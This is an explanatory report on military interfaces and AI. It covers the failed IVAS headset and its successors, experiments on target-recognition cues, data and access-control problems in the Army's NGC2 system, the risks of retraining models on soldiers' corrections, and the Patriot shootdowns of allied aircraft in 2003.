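
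Most soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headaches, eyestrain, nausea, dizziness, disorientation, neck strain or tunnel vision. DOT&E gives no figure for soldiers' confidence in the device, but describes user acceptance as low and says soldiers preferred their existing radios, maps and night-vision goggles. That April, the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the Army had never set a minimum level of user acceptance for IVAS. Without one, a programme can count a trial as progress even when soldiers would rather not use the headset.

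The Army bought the headsets anyway, 5,000 of the first version and 5,000 of IVAS 1.1, which had a better low-light sensor. It also commissioned a redesign, IVAS 1.2, which changed the shape of the headset and narrowed the field of view from 70 to 60 degrees. Two infantry squads tried this version in August 2024. According to DOT&E's report for that fiscal year, the programme's own managers ran these trials and did not try to reproduce realistic combat conditions.

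The realistic test of the redesigned IVAS was due in April 2025. That month the Army cancelled it, approved the transfer of Microsoft's contract to Anduril and stopped all further testing and production of IVAS, according to DOT&E's 2025 report. The redesign therefore never went through the kind of test in which the first version had failed.

In June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported that the nearly 10,000 headsets of the first two IVAS versions would go into storage, with some perhaps used for testing. The programme had cost about $1.8 billion, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army bought 10,000 IVAS headsets. Soldiers won't use them*. The Army replied that, after buying the headsets, it had decided not to issue them because of soldiers' feedback and poor reliability. It also said that the sensor and reliability problems had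 been largely fixed in more than 400 prototypes of IVAS 1.2, but that this version cost too much to produce in large numbers. Some of those prototypes have since been used on patrols at the Mexican border.

Carmen Malone, who audits weapons programmes for the inspector general, blamed fast-moving requirements that led the Army to adopt immature technology. That explains the delays better than the purchase, because the Army had evidence of low user acceptance before the second 5,000 headsets arrived.

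### Was it the headset or the information?

IVAS could have failed because it was unpleasant to wear, because it showed soldiers the wrong things, or both. The following table sorts the soldiers' main complaints by likely cause. The sorting is an interpretation, since the trial did not separate the causes.

| Complaint in 2022 | Likely cause | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nausea, dizziness, headaches, eyestrain | Optics | Less delay, sharper and better-aligned images |
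| Neck strain, bulk | Weight and fit | Move parts from the head to the body |
| Poor view in low light | Sensors | A better low-light camera |
| Limited peripheral vision | Optics and shape | A more open frame |
| Difficulty shooting | Fit with the rifle, perhaps clutter | Change the shape, simplify the sight picture |
| Trouble telling friend from foe | Sensors, perhaps missing or unclear symbols | A sharper image, reliable marking of friendly troops |

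Most of these complaints are about the physical headset. Only the last two could come from information design, and a blurred image is a simpler explanation even for those. The controls are a clearer example of an interface problem. Quay Barnett, who runs Anduril's work on soldier equipment, told DefenseScoop that the old buttons "were not good" and that the company had cut some functions from about 21 clicks to two. Barnett has a reason to criticize the old controls because Anduril is selling the replacement, but a soldier who needs 21 clicks to change a setting probably won't change it.

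The 2022 trial changed the display, sensors, controls and software all at once, so although it is strong evidence against that headset, it is only weak evidence about whether soldiers benefit from seeing maps and target markers in front of their eyes. Even a lighter headset that soldiers enjoy wearing might distract them. The Army could test the effect of the symbols by having soldiers use the same comfortable headset once with the symbols on and once with them off.

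### Where Soldier Borne Mission Command stands

The successor, Soldier Borne Mission Command (SBMC), also aims to put night vision, maps, AI and drone controls in front of a soldier's eyes. Three companies are building prototypes. Anduril has a $159 million contract, and the start-up Rivet has one for $195 million. Elbit Systems of America joined in March 2026 with a $120.5 million contract, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Elbit America Awarded U.S. Army Contract* (2026). Elbit planned to deliver and test prototypes the same year, according to Defense Daily's *Army Taps Elbit America To Join SBMC Development Effort*.

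Anduril's first version uses glasses it developed with Meta and Oakley. At night, the soldier lowers a bar of sensors over them. Army Rangers tested this version near Seattle in early August 2026. Barnett said the design was a good way to test the display but the wrong solution for night use.

The second version replaces the bar with a digital night-vision display close to the eye. Anduril says this display gives a view about 70% wider than current night-vision equipment and can show the same symbols at night as by day. The company plans to deliver 170 of these prototypes, with tests starting in late January or February 2027. The Army could choose a winner for production in fiscal 2028.

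Rivet has delivered its first 70 prototypes of toughened smart glasses, according to Military Times' *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses* (2026). The company first planned to help infantry with navigation and targeting, but now also wants the glasses to guide soldiers through repairs they seldom do. Repair work suits the glasses better in some ways, because a mechanic needs both hands but has time to read and can check each step against the machine being repaired.

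Specifications suggest that headsets have become more comfortable. Anduril's display weighs about 110 grams, though the computer, battery and controller add weight elsewhere on the body. EagleEye, a separate headset that the company funded itself, has its battery in the chest plate, which reduces the load on the neck but not the total weight the soldier carries.

There is less evidence on whether the information helps. In August, Anduril was still waiting for the Army's permission to release the Rangers' comments. Wong thinks it may take years of field testing to learn whether such glasses are useful to soldiers.

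### What happens when software highlights targets

Aided target recognition software examines a camera image and marks possible targets for a person. In several experiments, mostly in simulators, it helped soldiers a lot with finding possible targets but much less with deciding what those targets were.

*Spatial Accuracy Requirements for Visual Search Cues* (Graybeal, Gerrity and colleagues, 2024) tested how precisely a marker has to point. Each of 29 soldiers searched 150 simulated thermal scenes for the one person holding a rifle, with a minute for each. Sometimes a marker pointed exactly at that person, sometimes it was off by one, three or five degrees, and sometimes there was none.

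| Marker | Found, all distances | Found, longest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| 1 degree off | 99.5% | 98.6% |
| 3 degrees off | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 degrees off | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| None | 88.6% | 70.6% |

Crowds made searching without a marker much harder. With half a metre between people at the longest distance, unaided soldiers found the armed person only 39% of the time. Even a marker five degrees off saved almost 13 seconds on average at that distance, and still showed soldiers roughly where to look. Five degrees is a large error outdoors, since it puts the marker about 26 metres to one side of someone 300 metres away.

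False alarms were rare. Soldiers picked the wrong spot in 22 searches, or about one in every 200 scenes, and ran out of time in another 105. But the task made false alarms unlikely. Every scene contained exactly one armed person, nobody else held anything that looked like a weapon, and the marker always belonged to the right person. The soldiers also sat at a desk with a large monitor.

The searches without a marker show roughly how likely soldiers are to find a target that the software misses. At the longest distance, their chance of finding it fell from 99% with a marker to 71% without one. A real miss could be worse. In the experiment, soldiers knew from an empty screen that they had to search for themselves, but software in the field might mark two people and miss a third, and the display would still appear to be working.

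In *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony et al., 2022), forty soldiers guarded a virtual checkpoint while another soldier walked towards them among civilians. The participants had to decide from the approaching soldier's camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let the soldier pass. The software drew a yellow box around the soldier in one round, added a soft glow in another, and left the soldier unmarked in a third. Each civilian also had a one-in-three chance of being falsely marked. Three or four civilians were marked at a time, so only about one marker in four or five was on the soldier.

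The markers did not help participants notice the approaching soldier sooner or judge the uniform more accurately. The box marking a person did not show which side that person was on, so it was of little use once the participant had spotted them. Overall, soldiers misjudged 15% of enemies and 31% of friendly soldiers. They got 6.6% wrong when the uniform's pattern was clear and 50% wrong when it was almost evenly mixed.

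The participants also had to report a civilian who appeared in a nearby window, a task outside the software's job. They did so 87.5% of the time, and neither kind of marker clearly changed the overall rate. In earlier studies that Gardony and colleagues review, however, strong highlights drew people's attention away from unmarked targets, and some doctors reading medical scans stopped searching too soon. The checkpoint test may have been too easy to reveal the same effect, because the civilian kept moving, appeared in only four possible windows and turned up in most rounds. The software also never missed the approaching soldier.

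With the soft glow, participants may have been more likely to miss a civilian who appeared while they were already looking at the approaching soldier. They detected the civilian 81% of the time in that case, compared with 90% when the timing did not depend on their gaze. The researchers treat this result as tentative.

In a follow-up, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) added more information about friend and foe to the markers. The 29 soldiers saw either a bar or a row of ten dots above the box, which filled up as the software's confidence that the person was an enemy increased. There was little evidence that either display reduced errors.

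The follow-up also put soldiers under more pressure by awarding points and occasionally letting the enemy shoot first. Average response time fell from 15.7 seconds to 3.3, and the error rate on the clearest uniforms rose from 6.6% to about 27%. The two experiments differed in other ways, so time pressure may not explain the whole increase. The follow-up is probably closer to what a soldier faces at a real checkpoint.

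The most worrying result concerned distant soldiers in clear uniforms. With only a box, about 18% of participants' "enemy" answers were wrong. With the dots, about 33% were. The plausible ranges for the two figures overlap, so the exact increase is uncertain. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers relied more on the software when the target was hard to see. Soldiers therefore appear to have relied on it most at long range, where its estimate was least accurate in this simulation. The estimate improved as the person approached.

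A safer display might mark a distant figure as "person" and show no threat estimate until the picture is good enough. But even a plain box can hint at identity if the software detects one kind of target more often than another. In *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, researchers deliberately gave 28 soldiers software with this bias, so that the highlight could serve as a clue to identity. A system trained mostly on pictures of enemy uniforms could have the same bias by accident, and soldiers might learn to read every box as "enemy".

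An AI system can also mistake a lookalike for the target. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) tested arrows, small maps and icons as search cues in a headset. In one condition, 17% of the cues led to an object that resembled the target, an error a recognition model might make. The cues helped people search but were sometimes too persuasive. The recovery vehicle in the wood, with its folded crane, would have been such a lookalike.

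### How many drones can one soldier watch?

A soldier who controls drones takes on a second task. Chen and Terrence, working with the Army Research Laboratory, simulated one person working as both a vehicle's gunner and its robot operator, and measured performance and workload. The gunner received target cues by sight and touch. Touch is useful because the gunner is already watching the robot's video.

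Some cues tended to give false alarms, which make the gunner look away from the robot for nothing. Others tended to miss targets, so the gunner must keep searching even when there is no cue. This set-up tests whether one person can do both jobs, but it does not give the maximum number of drones a person can handle. For a rifleman, though, combining the jobs may be harder than handling more drones, since the shooting does not stop while a drone needs attention.

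NASA's Task Load Index is a common questionnaire for measuring workload, in which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It can reveal problems with a display that don't show up in error rates. In the first checkpoint experiment, average frustration was 45 with the soft glow and 36 with no marker, although the other five ratings and the overall error rate barely differed. Some participants said the glow hurt their eyes. A trial of drone control could collect the same ratings with two, four and eight drones, and also count how many nearby threats the soldier missed.

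As a rough estimate of the limit, if each drone needs 15 seconds of attention every two minutes, a person who does nothing else can handle eight. A rifleman who can spare a third of the time can handle two. Even these numbers assume that no two drones need help at once. If they do, the soldier faces the same problem as with Wong's radio.

Some companies propose to raise the limit by putting an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a person's behalf, between the soldier and the machines. Dave Marra, Rivet's chief executive, told Military Times in October 2026 that agents and robots should eventually be able to task each other. Soldiers would speak in "common language, not command language". In his example, a soldier tells a drone that there is a target over a hill and asks it to circle there and send back video. Anduril plans a similar system, in which language models from Google,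 Meta and Anthropic would turn speech into commands, according to RBC-Ukraine. Those models would have to run on the soldier's own equipment, because there is no 5G network at the front.

An agent would reduce the time a soldier spends steering drones more than the time spent checking their reports. Suppose it cuts the attention each drone needs from 15 seconds every two minutes to five. A rifleman who can spare a third of their time could then handle eight drones. But if each drone sends one false report every five minutes, the rifleman would have 96 to check every hour. At ten seconds per report, the drones would take up about 60% of the rifleman's time, leaving about 40% for watching the treeline.

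The agent could check the reports and pass on only the serious ones, but it might discard a report of a real threat. The filter that hides plans from a commander poses the same problem, but a soldier has far less time to notice the error.

Spoken orders are also easy to misunderstand. "That hill" may be obvious to the soldier looking at it, while the agent has to choose between three. Cameras in the glasses can help by showing which way the soldier is facing. Before the drone takes off, the display could outline the chosen hill for the soldier to confirm with one button press. This takes a second or two, much less time than the soldier would lose watching video of the wrong hill.

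## How do the points where people touch a system shape its data?

An interface touch point is any place where a person enters data into a system, reads or corrects its output, or approves an action. For example, when a soldier presses a button to confirm which hill a drone should fly to, the system records who chose the hill and when. People elsewhere see only what came through these points, so a badly designed form on a tablet can mislead a general who never uses it.

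Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a U.S. Army system, has many touch points. It replaces older systems that each handled one job, such as artillery, supply or airspace. It is meant to let "every echelon from Soldier to Corps" run applications and AI on shared data, according to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026). By July 2026, it combined more than 40 applications from over 60 companies, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026).

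### Entering a report

An earlier version of the NGC2 tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly, in combat gloves, inside moving vehicles. A soldier facing this may delay a report or give it by radio instead. A radio report enters the database only if someone listening types it in. Commanders pressed the companies to change the software so that soldiers log in once. Axios found that some soldiers at the July trial still kept whiteboard maps as backups while they learned to use the tablets. If they update the whiteboard first, everyone who relies on the tablet data sees older information.

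Late reports do the most harm when they come from the busiest units. Suppose three artillery batteries start the day with 300 shells each. Two have a quiet morning, fire 20 shells each and report 280 left. The third fires 200 and has no time to report. The brigade's screen shows 860 shells, while the true number is 660. It also shows the third battery as the best supplied, although it has only 100 shells left and needs a delivery before the others do.

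The software could avoid part of this error by counting the shells in each fire order it sends. That count would miss shells that the enemy destroyed or that one battery lent to another, so somebody has to check the stock occasionally. Each figure also needs to show its age, like the symbols on a soldier's map.

The choices on a form also shape the data. In the earlier example, the private's doubt stayed in a typed note that the sergeant never opened. With three buttons, "launcher", "crane" and "can't tell", the private could have recorded the doubt in one tap, and the software could have shown it beside the red symbol. If a form has no "can't tell" button, people who are unsure have to guess, and their guesses look the same as everyone else's observations.

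### The Marine Corps replaces its written reports

Until July 2026, Marine units wrote their situation reports as prose. Each headquarters combined the reports from below by hand and sent a new one up. The U.S. Marine Corps (2026) says this took time and created information silos. If four headquarters in a row each take an hour, the news is four hours old when the last one sends it on.

Since July 7, units have had to file these reports through the Operational Data Integration Nexus (ODIN), an application inside Maven. ODIN uses structured data, with facts in separate fields that a computer can add up and compare. It also replaces the manual process for after-action reviews, according to Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026).

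Structured reports are faster to combine, but they can lose caveats. A Marine might write that a bridge will carry trucks but probably not tanks. If the form has only a yes-or-no field for whether the bridge is open, the answer is "yes", and a tank company may drive towards it. A good form would have a field for the heaviest vehicle the bridge can carry and room for a comment.

The data also depends on who enters it. Every unit has had to use ODIN for its reports since early July, but according to Terrill's figures, few Marines use Maven in any given month, so a few people in each unit are probably entering what others saw. They may have more time to fill in the form properly, but to answer a question about the bridge they would have to find the Marine who saw it.

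### Why data on friendly forces is the main obstacle

For many details that planning software needs, commanders may know more about the enemy than about friendly forces. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco therefore conclude that data is a bigger obstacle than software. Much of the data is in PowerPoint slides and in spreadsheets that each unit designs for itself. Artillery units regularly report on ammunition, fuel and maintenance, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

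In one example, a target requires four long-range AGM-158B missiles. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two available F-35s, each able to carry two of the missiles, so the plan looks complete. But crews need a specific qualification to use this missile, and the database does not include pilots' qualifications.

If the software treats the blank as "yes", it may order a mission that the pilots are not qualified to fly. If it treats the blank as "no", it hides a workable plan, as a pass-or-fail filter would. It is better to show the plan with a warning that somebody must ask the squadron whether the pilots are qualified. If 80% of the squadron's pilots are qualified and the two are chosen at random, the chance that both are qualified is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If only one is, the squadron can deliver two missiles instead of four.

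A planner can settle the question with one telephone call, but the air tasking process routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time. If 200 targets each required one five-minute call, a single planner would spend nearly 17 hours on the phone. Planners also ask whether fuel tanks are available to extend an aircraft's range, and which missiles a ship can still fire when half its launch cells are broken.

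People who hold this data are often reluctant to share it because they worry that others will misread it, overlook its limits or find mistakes in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider these concerns reasonable, but want the owners to help connect the data properly instead of withholding it. Incentives are also a problem, because a squadron clerk who updates a pilot's record does extra work that mostly benefits a planner at another headquarters. The clerk is more likely to keep the record current if the same entry also fills in the squadron's own flying schedule.

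The Pentagon has long known about the wider problem. A 2006 defence review called for common data standards, and a January 2026 order from the defence secretary again told the services to catalogue and share their data. Between the two, the military made good progress in sharing intelligence and the locations of friendly units, but little in sharing data on ammunition stocks, truck availability or pilots' qualifications. One likely reason is that a satellite receiver can report a truck's position automatically, while a person usually has to record that its driver is ill.

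The conclusion rests on two case studies of systems that nobody has built, so the writers could not measure how much each obstacle would delay the systems. However, Robert Shaffer, the deputy director of intelligence at U.S. Space Command, describes a similar problem in GovCIO Media & Research's *Military Leaders Say AI Needs Better Data to Reach the Battlefield*. He said the hardest part of adopting AI was giving it the material it needs in the right secure setting.

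### Labelling data and finding it again

A tag is a label that software can read, such as the time a picture was taken, its subject or its level of secrecy. Some tags help people find data, and others determine who may see it. A device can add the time, place and sender automatically, so the soldier enters only what the device cannot supply. The Pentagon's guidance also includes plans for central algorithms to help tag data, according to the NSA's *Data Pillar*.

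A secrecy tag that is too strict can hide a warning from the person who needs it. Suppose the private's picture of the vehicle is open to the whole company, but the radar signal comes from a secret sensor. When the sergeant merges the two, the new record takes the stricter tag. The captain, three kilometres from the vehicle, may then be unable to open the record. The system could send the captain the vehicle's position and type without naming the sensor.

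Tags also limit what a search can find. A staff officer who searches for "air-defence vehicles, over 80%" finds the merged record, but a search for "crane" would miss it unless the software also searches the private's note. An empty result may mean that there are no enemy vehicles in a valley, that nobody has looked there, or that the officer lacks permission to see the reports. The screen should distinguish these cases where it can, though telling the officer that hidden reports exist may reveal a secret.

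DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that soldiers at the July trial said some NGC2 applications did not show all the data they needed. Such gaps also affect the database, because people correct only the records they open. If every staff officer filters out labels below 80% confidence, mistakes among those labels stay in the database, including real launchers that the model marked as doubtful.

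### What a click on "approve" records

When the sergeant accepted the merger, the system recorded a name, a time and the word "accepted". It would have recorded the same thing whether the sergeant had studied both sources for five minutes or tapped the button to clear the queue. An investigator could tell from the record that the sergeant approved the merger, but not whether anybody checked it.

The software could also record which pictures and notes the sergeant opened. These records would be useful but imperfect evidence of what the sergeant checked, since a picture may stay open while the sergeant answers the radio. If every approval required a written reason, the sergeant would probably just write "ok" for all thirty. A better design would ask for a reason only when something is unusual, such as an unread note or a merger that raises the confidence from 70% to 90%. It could also offer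 two buttons, "checked" and "passed on unchecked". A busy sergeant could then admit to not checking a picture without stopping work, and the division would know that it still had to look at it.

Corrections need similar care. If a technician overwrites "air-defence vehicle" with "recovery vehicle", the database becomes accurate but no longer shows what the division commander believed when approving the strike. The system should keep both versions, with the time of the change, and alert everyone who used the old one, including the theatre headquarters.

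### The memo of September 2025

An activity log records who opened, changed or approved something, and when. On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer in the Army's information office, warned in an internal memo that the NGC2 prototype did not have one. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," the memo read, according to a Reuters report that BNN Bloomberg published as *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*.

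The prototype also lacked role-based access, which lets each user see and change only the data their job requires. Any authorised user could reach all the applications and data, whatever their security clearance. A soldier who needed only a map of friendly positions could have opened secret intelligence, and the Army would have had no record of it.

The memo also found that some outside companies' applications had not gone through the Army's security checks. One contained 25 serious weaknesses, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight, according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

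Anduril, which leads the companies building the prototype, replied that the memo described an outdated version and that the problems had already been addressed. Palantir, one of its partners, said nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform, but the memo's complaints about access and logging concerned the combined system. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's superior, described the memo as part of the process for finding and fixing weaknesses.

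The first exercise with the division went ahead on September 15, ten days after the memo, and the Army said there was no delay, according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. It is much better to find such faults in a prototype than in a war, but ten days is a short time to define what thousands of people may see. The Army's *Accelerating Transformation* lists data access control among the concerns it was working to address.

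There is some later evidence of better monitoring. Axios reports that during testing in 2026, software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked for an intruder. This shows that the Army could monitor applications, but monitoring people is a separate task because a spy with a valid account may use every application normally.

### The 2026 trials and the audit

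The 4th Infantry Division in Colorado tested NGC2 in steps. The first exercise, in September 2025, used one howitzer, and the next used three. Defense One's *Army moves to link a full division with its next-gen C2 prototype* (2026) reports that an exercise in early 2026 added supply data and soldiers' vital signs. In May the division used the system across its training grounds under simulated cyber and electronic attack. The 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested a second version, built by a team led by Lockheed Martin.

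In June the Army chose Anduril to lead a common data layer, the shared store that feeds the applications, for both divisions. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) says that Palantir and another company, Raft, will also work on it. A common layer should make it easier to apply the same access rule in every application, but a mistake in one rule can then expose data in all of them.

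The largest trial involved about 10,000 people in the Californian desert in late July. DefenseScoop reports that front-line troops found live location tracking and some of the AI applications useful. Equipment also overheated and connections failed fairly often. Some soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Overheating can also leave the map out of date, because it shows a unit's last known position while the unit's antenna is off. The division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, called the system "ready, but not done", and the Army decided to extend it to I Corps, a headquarters in Washington state.

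The Government Accountability Office's August audit, *Army Modernization* (2026), credits the Army with collecting feedback from users and changing the design in response. The Army hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, but it has neither a schedule showing when each unit will be equipped nor an estimate of the total cost. The Pentagon accepted the audit's two recommendations, which were to produce the schedule and the estimate.

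The audit's findings concern schedule and cost, so they do not show whether the problems in Chiulli's memo are gone. Of the roughly $3.3 billion that the Army requested for fiscal 2026, $140 million, or about 4%, was for the data layer, while almost 90% was for radios and computers. The small share does not prove neglect, because hardware for a whole army costs more than shared software. But new hardware will not fill in missing data, such as a pilot's qualification.

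### Why more kinds of user make access harder

A system used only by intelligence analysts may need just one access rule, but NGC2 has to serve a medic, a tank driver, a supply clerk and a corps commander, who need different data. For example, a medic needs soldiers' vital signs to find the wounded, and a platoon leader may need them to know who is exhausted. A supply clerk does not need them, and an enemy who obtained them could learn which units were close to collapse.

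Defining a separate access role for every case soon becomes impractical. Nine echelons and five kinds of user make 45 combinations, and adding three levels of secrecy and ten allied nations makes 1,350. The Army therefore wants attribute-based access control, which grants or denies each request based on facts about the person and the data, such as clearance, unit and nationality. GovCIO Media & Research's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* reports that Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said soon after the memo that this approach requires the Army to work out how to tag and label its data.

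The facts about people must also be current. If a captain is wounded and a lieutenant takes over the company, the lieutenant needs the captain's access within minutes, but units are slow to record this kind of change. One solution is an emergency button that gives the lieutenant access at once and alerts the battalion. The access expires after a few hours unless somebody confirms it.

The Pentagon cannot impose its strict identity checks on allies' systems. FedTech (2025) describes an approach in which the system assesses the risk of each request before admitting an allied user, then uses tags to determine which parts of the shared map that user may see.

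More kinds of user also make logs harder to interpret. If 10,000 people each perform 200 actions a day, the log grows by two million entries daily, so software has to search it for suspicious behaviour. What counts as suspicious depends on the user's job. An intelligence analyst may open 500 reports in a morning as part of normal work, but if someone opens that many on a rifleman's tablet, the enemy may have captured it.

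Some convenient designs weaken the log. Logging in once saves a vehicle crew from typing passwords in gloves, but if three people share the tablet, everything they do is logged under one person's name. Having users tap their name before each approval would fix this for the few actions where it matters. A tablet without a connection must also store its log until the link returns, and if the enemy captures the tablet first, the log is lost.

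### When corrections can retrain a model

Technicians can use people's corrections as new training examples. Ellis planned to train NGC2's models, including those that recognise targets, on data from units at the Mexican border, according to Breaking Defense's *Here’s how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (2025). Joseph Welch, the Army official who leads NGC2, does not expect soldiers to spend much time labelling pictures by hand. He said that what they do with the software's recommendations is "in itself a form of reinforcement training", according to U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). If soldiers accept a label, the model could become more likely to produce it again.

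This works only if the technicians know why the soldier acted. The following table shows how the same action can have different meanings.

| Recorded action | What may have happened | What the model would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts "launcher" | The user studied the picture and agreed | A correct label |
| Accepts "launcher" | The user cleared the queue without looking | Its own guess |
| Rejects "launcher" | The user saw a crane | A useful correction |
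| Rejects "launcher" | The launcher was real but out of range | That a real launcher is something else |

Hurried approval can put many wrong labels into the training data and make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model labels 1,000 pictures and gets 800 right. Careful users correct 180 of the 200 errors, so only 2% of the labels that go back into training are wrong. Hurried users correct 40, which leaves 16% wrong. If the technicians measure accuracy by how often users accept a label, the model appears to be right 82% of the time with the careful users and 96% with the hurried ones, so the unit that checks least would seem to have the best model.

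Deference causes similar errors. A private may hesitate to mark a label as wrong after a general has approved a strike based on it. Users may also stop questioning a model that has been right all week. These errors are likely to cluster, because people tend to accept the mistakes that look most plausible. A model that labels folded cranes as launchers could then become more confident in that mistake with every update.

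A correction is therefore safest for training when the user opened the picture, knew what to look for and gave a reason, and when later evidence, such as the photographs that identified the recovery vehicle, supports it. When a label has no such evidence, two trained people could judge the picture separately, without seeing the model's answer. Technicians should keep some of these independently labelled pictures out of training and use them to test each update before soldiers receive it.

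Technicians also need a reliable activity log. If an intruder uses a captured tablet to enter 500 false corrections, technicians can use the log to find and remove them. Without it, they may have to throw away every correction from that period.

Even an accurate correction may fit only one place. During the second exercise, the division trained its model to label old vehicle wrecks on the firing range as tanks, because the wrecks were the practice targets. This made sense on the range, but on a battlefield full of burnt-out vehicles it could lead the software to recommend targets that are already destroyed. The wreck pictures need a "practice target" tag so that technicians can leave them out of a model meant for war.

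Corrections also reveal little about what the model misses. Welch said that soldiers can reject false targets quickly because the software has already shown them where to look, so they are "not searching everywhere". If the model fails to mark a launcher, they may therefore never correct the error. To find such misses, technicians have to ask people to search a random sample of the pictures in which the model marked nothing.

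## What happens when users cannot tell what the system is doing?

The user sees only the system's output and may have to act on it before learning how the system produced it. Technicians can search for the model's mistakes weeks later, away from combat and with better pictures.

The best-documented cases are old accidents involving Patriot, a US Army air-defence system, and Aegis, the combat system on many US warships. Both systems ran on hand-written rules at the time. There is less evidence about two recent cases, a missile strike on a school in Iran and Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, and the people involved dispute some of that evidence.

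### A British Tornado on its way home

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies each one. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise every shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it.

Shortly before 3 a.m. on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that a Patriot missile crew, who were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles, saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars, coming straight at them. Their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment sent the object an electronic challenge and got no reply. The crew fired, hitting the Tornado and killing both airmen.

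The software had classified the aircraft by its flight path and other features, including the missing IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and a Tornado starting its descent fit them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery received no IFF reply partly because the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the aircrew did not know about. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that with a wider view of the airspace, the battery crew would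 have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The board says the crew had about one minute, while John Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review for the Army Research Laboratory, says they had less than ten seconds. The two may have counted from different moments. The board had witness statements from both countries, so its figure is probably the better guide to the whole engagement. The crew might have been able to ask the neighbouring battery about the object in a minute, but in ten seconds they could do little more than accept or reject the label.

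The board also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats, with little attention to false alarms.

The US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The investigation attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's IFF. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted the rules among the causes, along with the software's criteria, the training and the planning of air routes.

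### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. Units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this precaution contributed to the next shootdown. Hawley is an engineering psychologist who has worked with Army air-defence systems for more than 35 years.

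On April 2, two Navy F/A-18 jets were returning to their aircraft carrier when a Patriot system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode and already had a target, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot.

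Hawley thinks the director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Human-factors specialists call this a mode error, in which a person takes an action that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have prepared the launchers and left the decision to fire with a person.

Accounts differ on what the system had detected. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, US Central Command found that a battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and that the coordination centre then designated its path as a missile track. Hawley's 2017 account says that radar interference had created a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which uses its own seeker near the end of its flight, looked for a missile and found the jet. If Hawley is right, the crew may not have known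 that they were firing near an aircraft. In both accounts, the mode meant that an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director, who had not stopped the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### What the investigators concluded

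The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and probably stopped every one. But by Hawley's count, two of American units' 11 engagements, or 18%, were against allied aircraft.

The panel identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems shared too little data, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot also operated largely automatically, which suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, over 4,000 for every enemy missile.

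If the software mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it will produce about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. Alongside the alarms for the nine real missiles, that makes nearly a third of its alarms wrong. In a war with 100 enemy missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, the same software would probably produce no false alarms at all. The symbol on the screen looks the same in both wars, but a crew should trust it much less in the first, because there are far more friendly flights for each missile.

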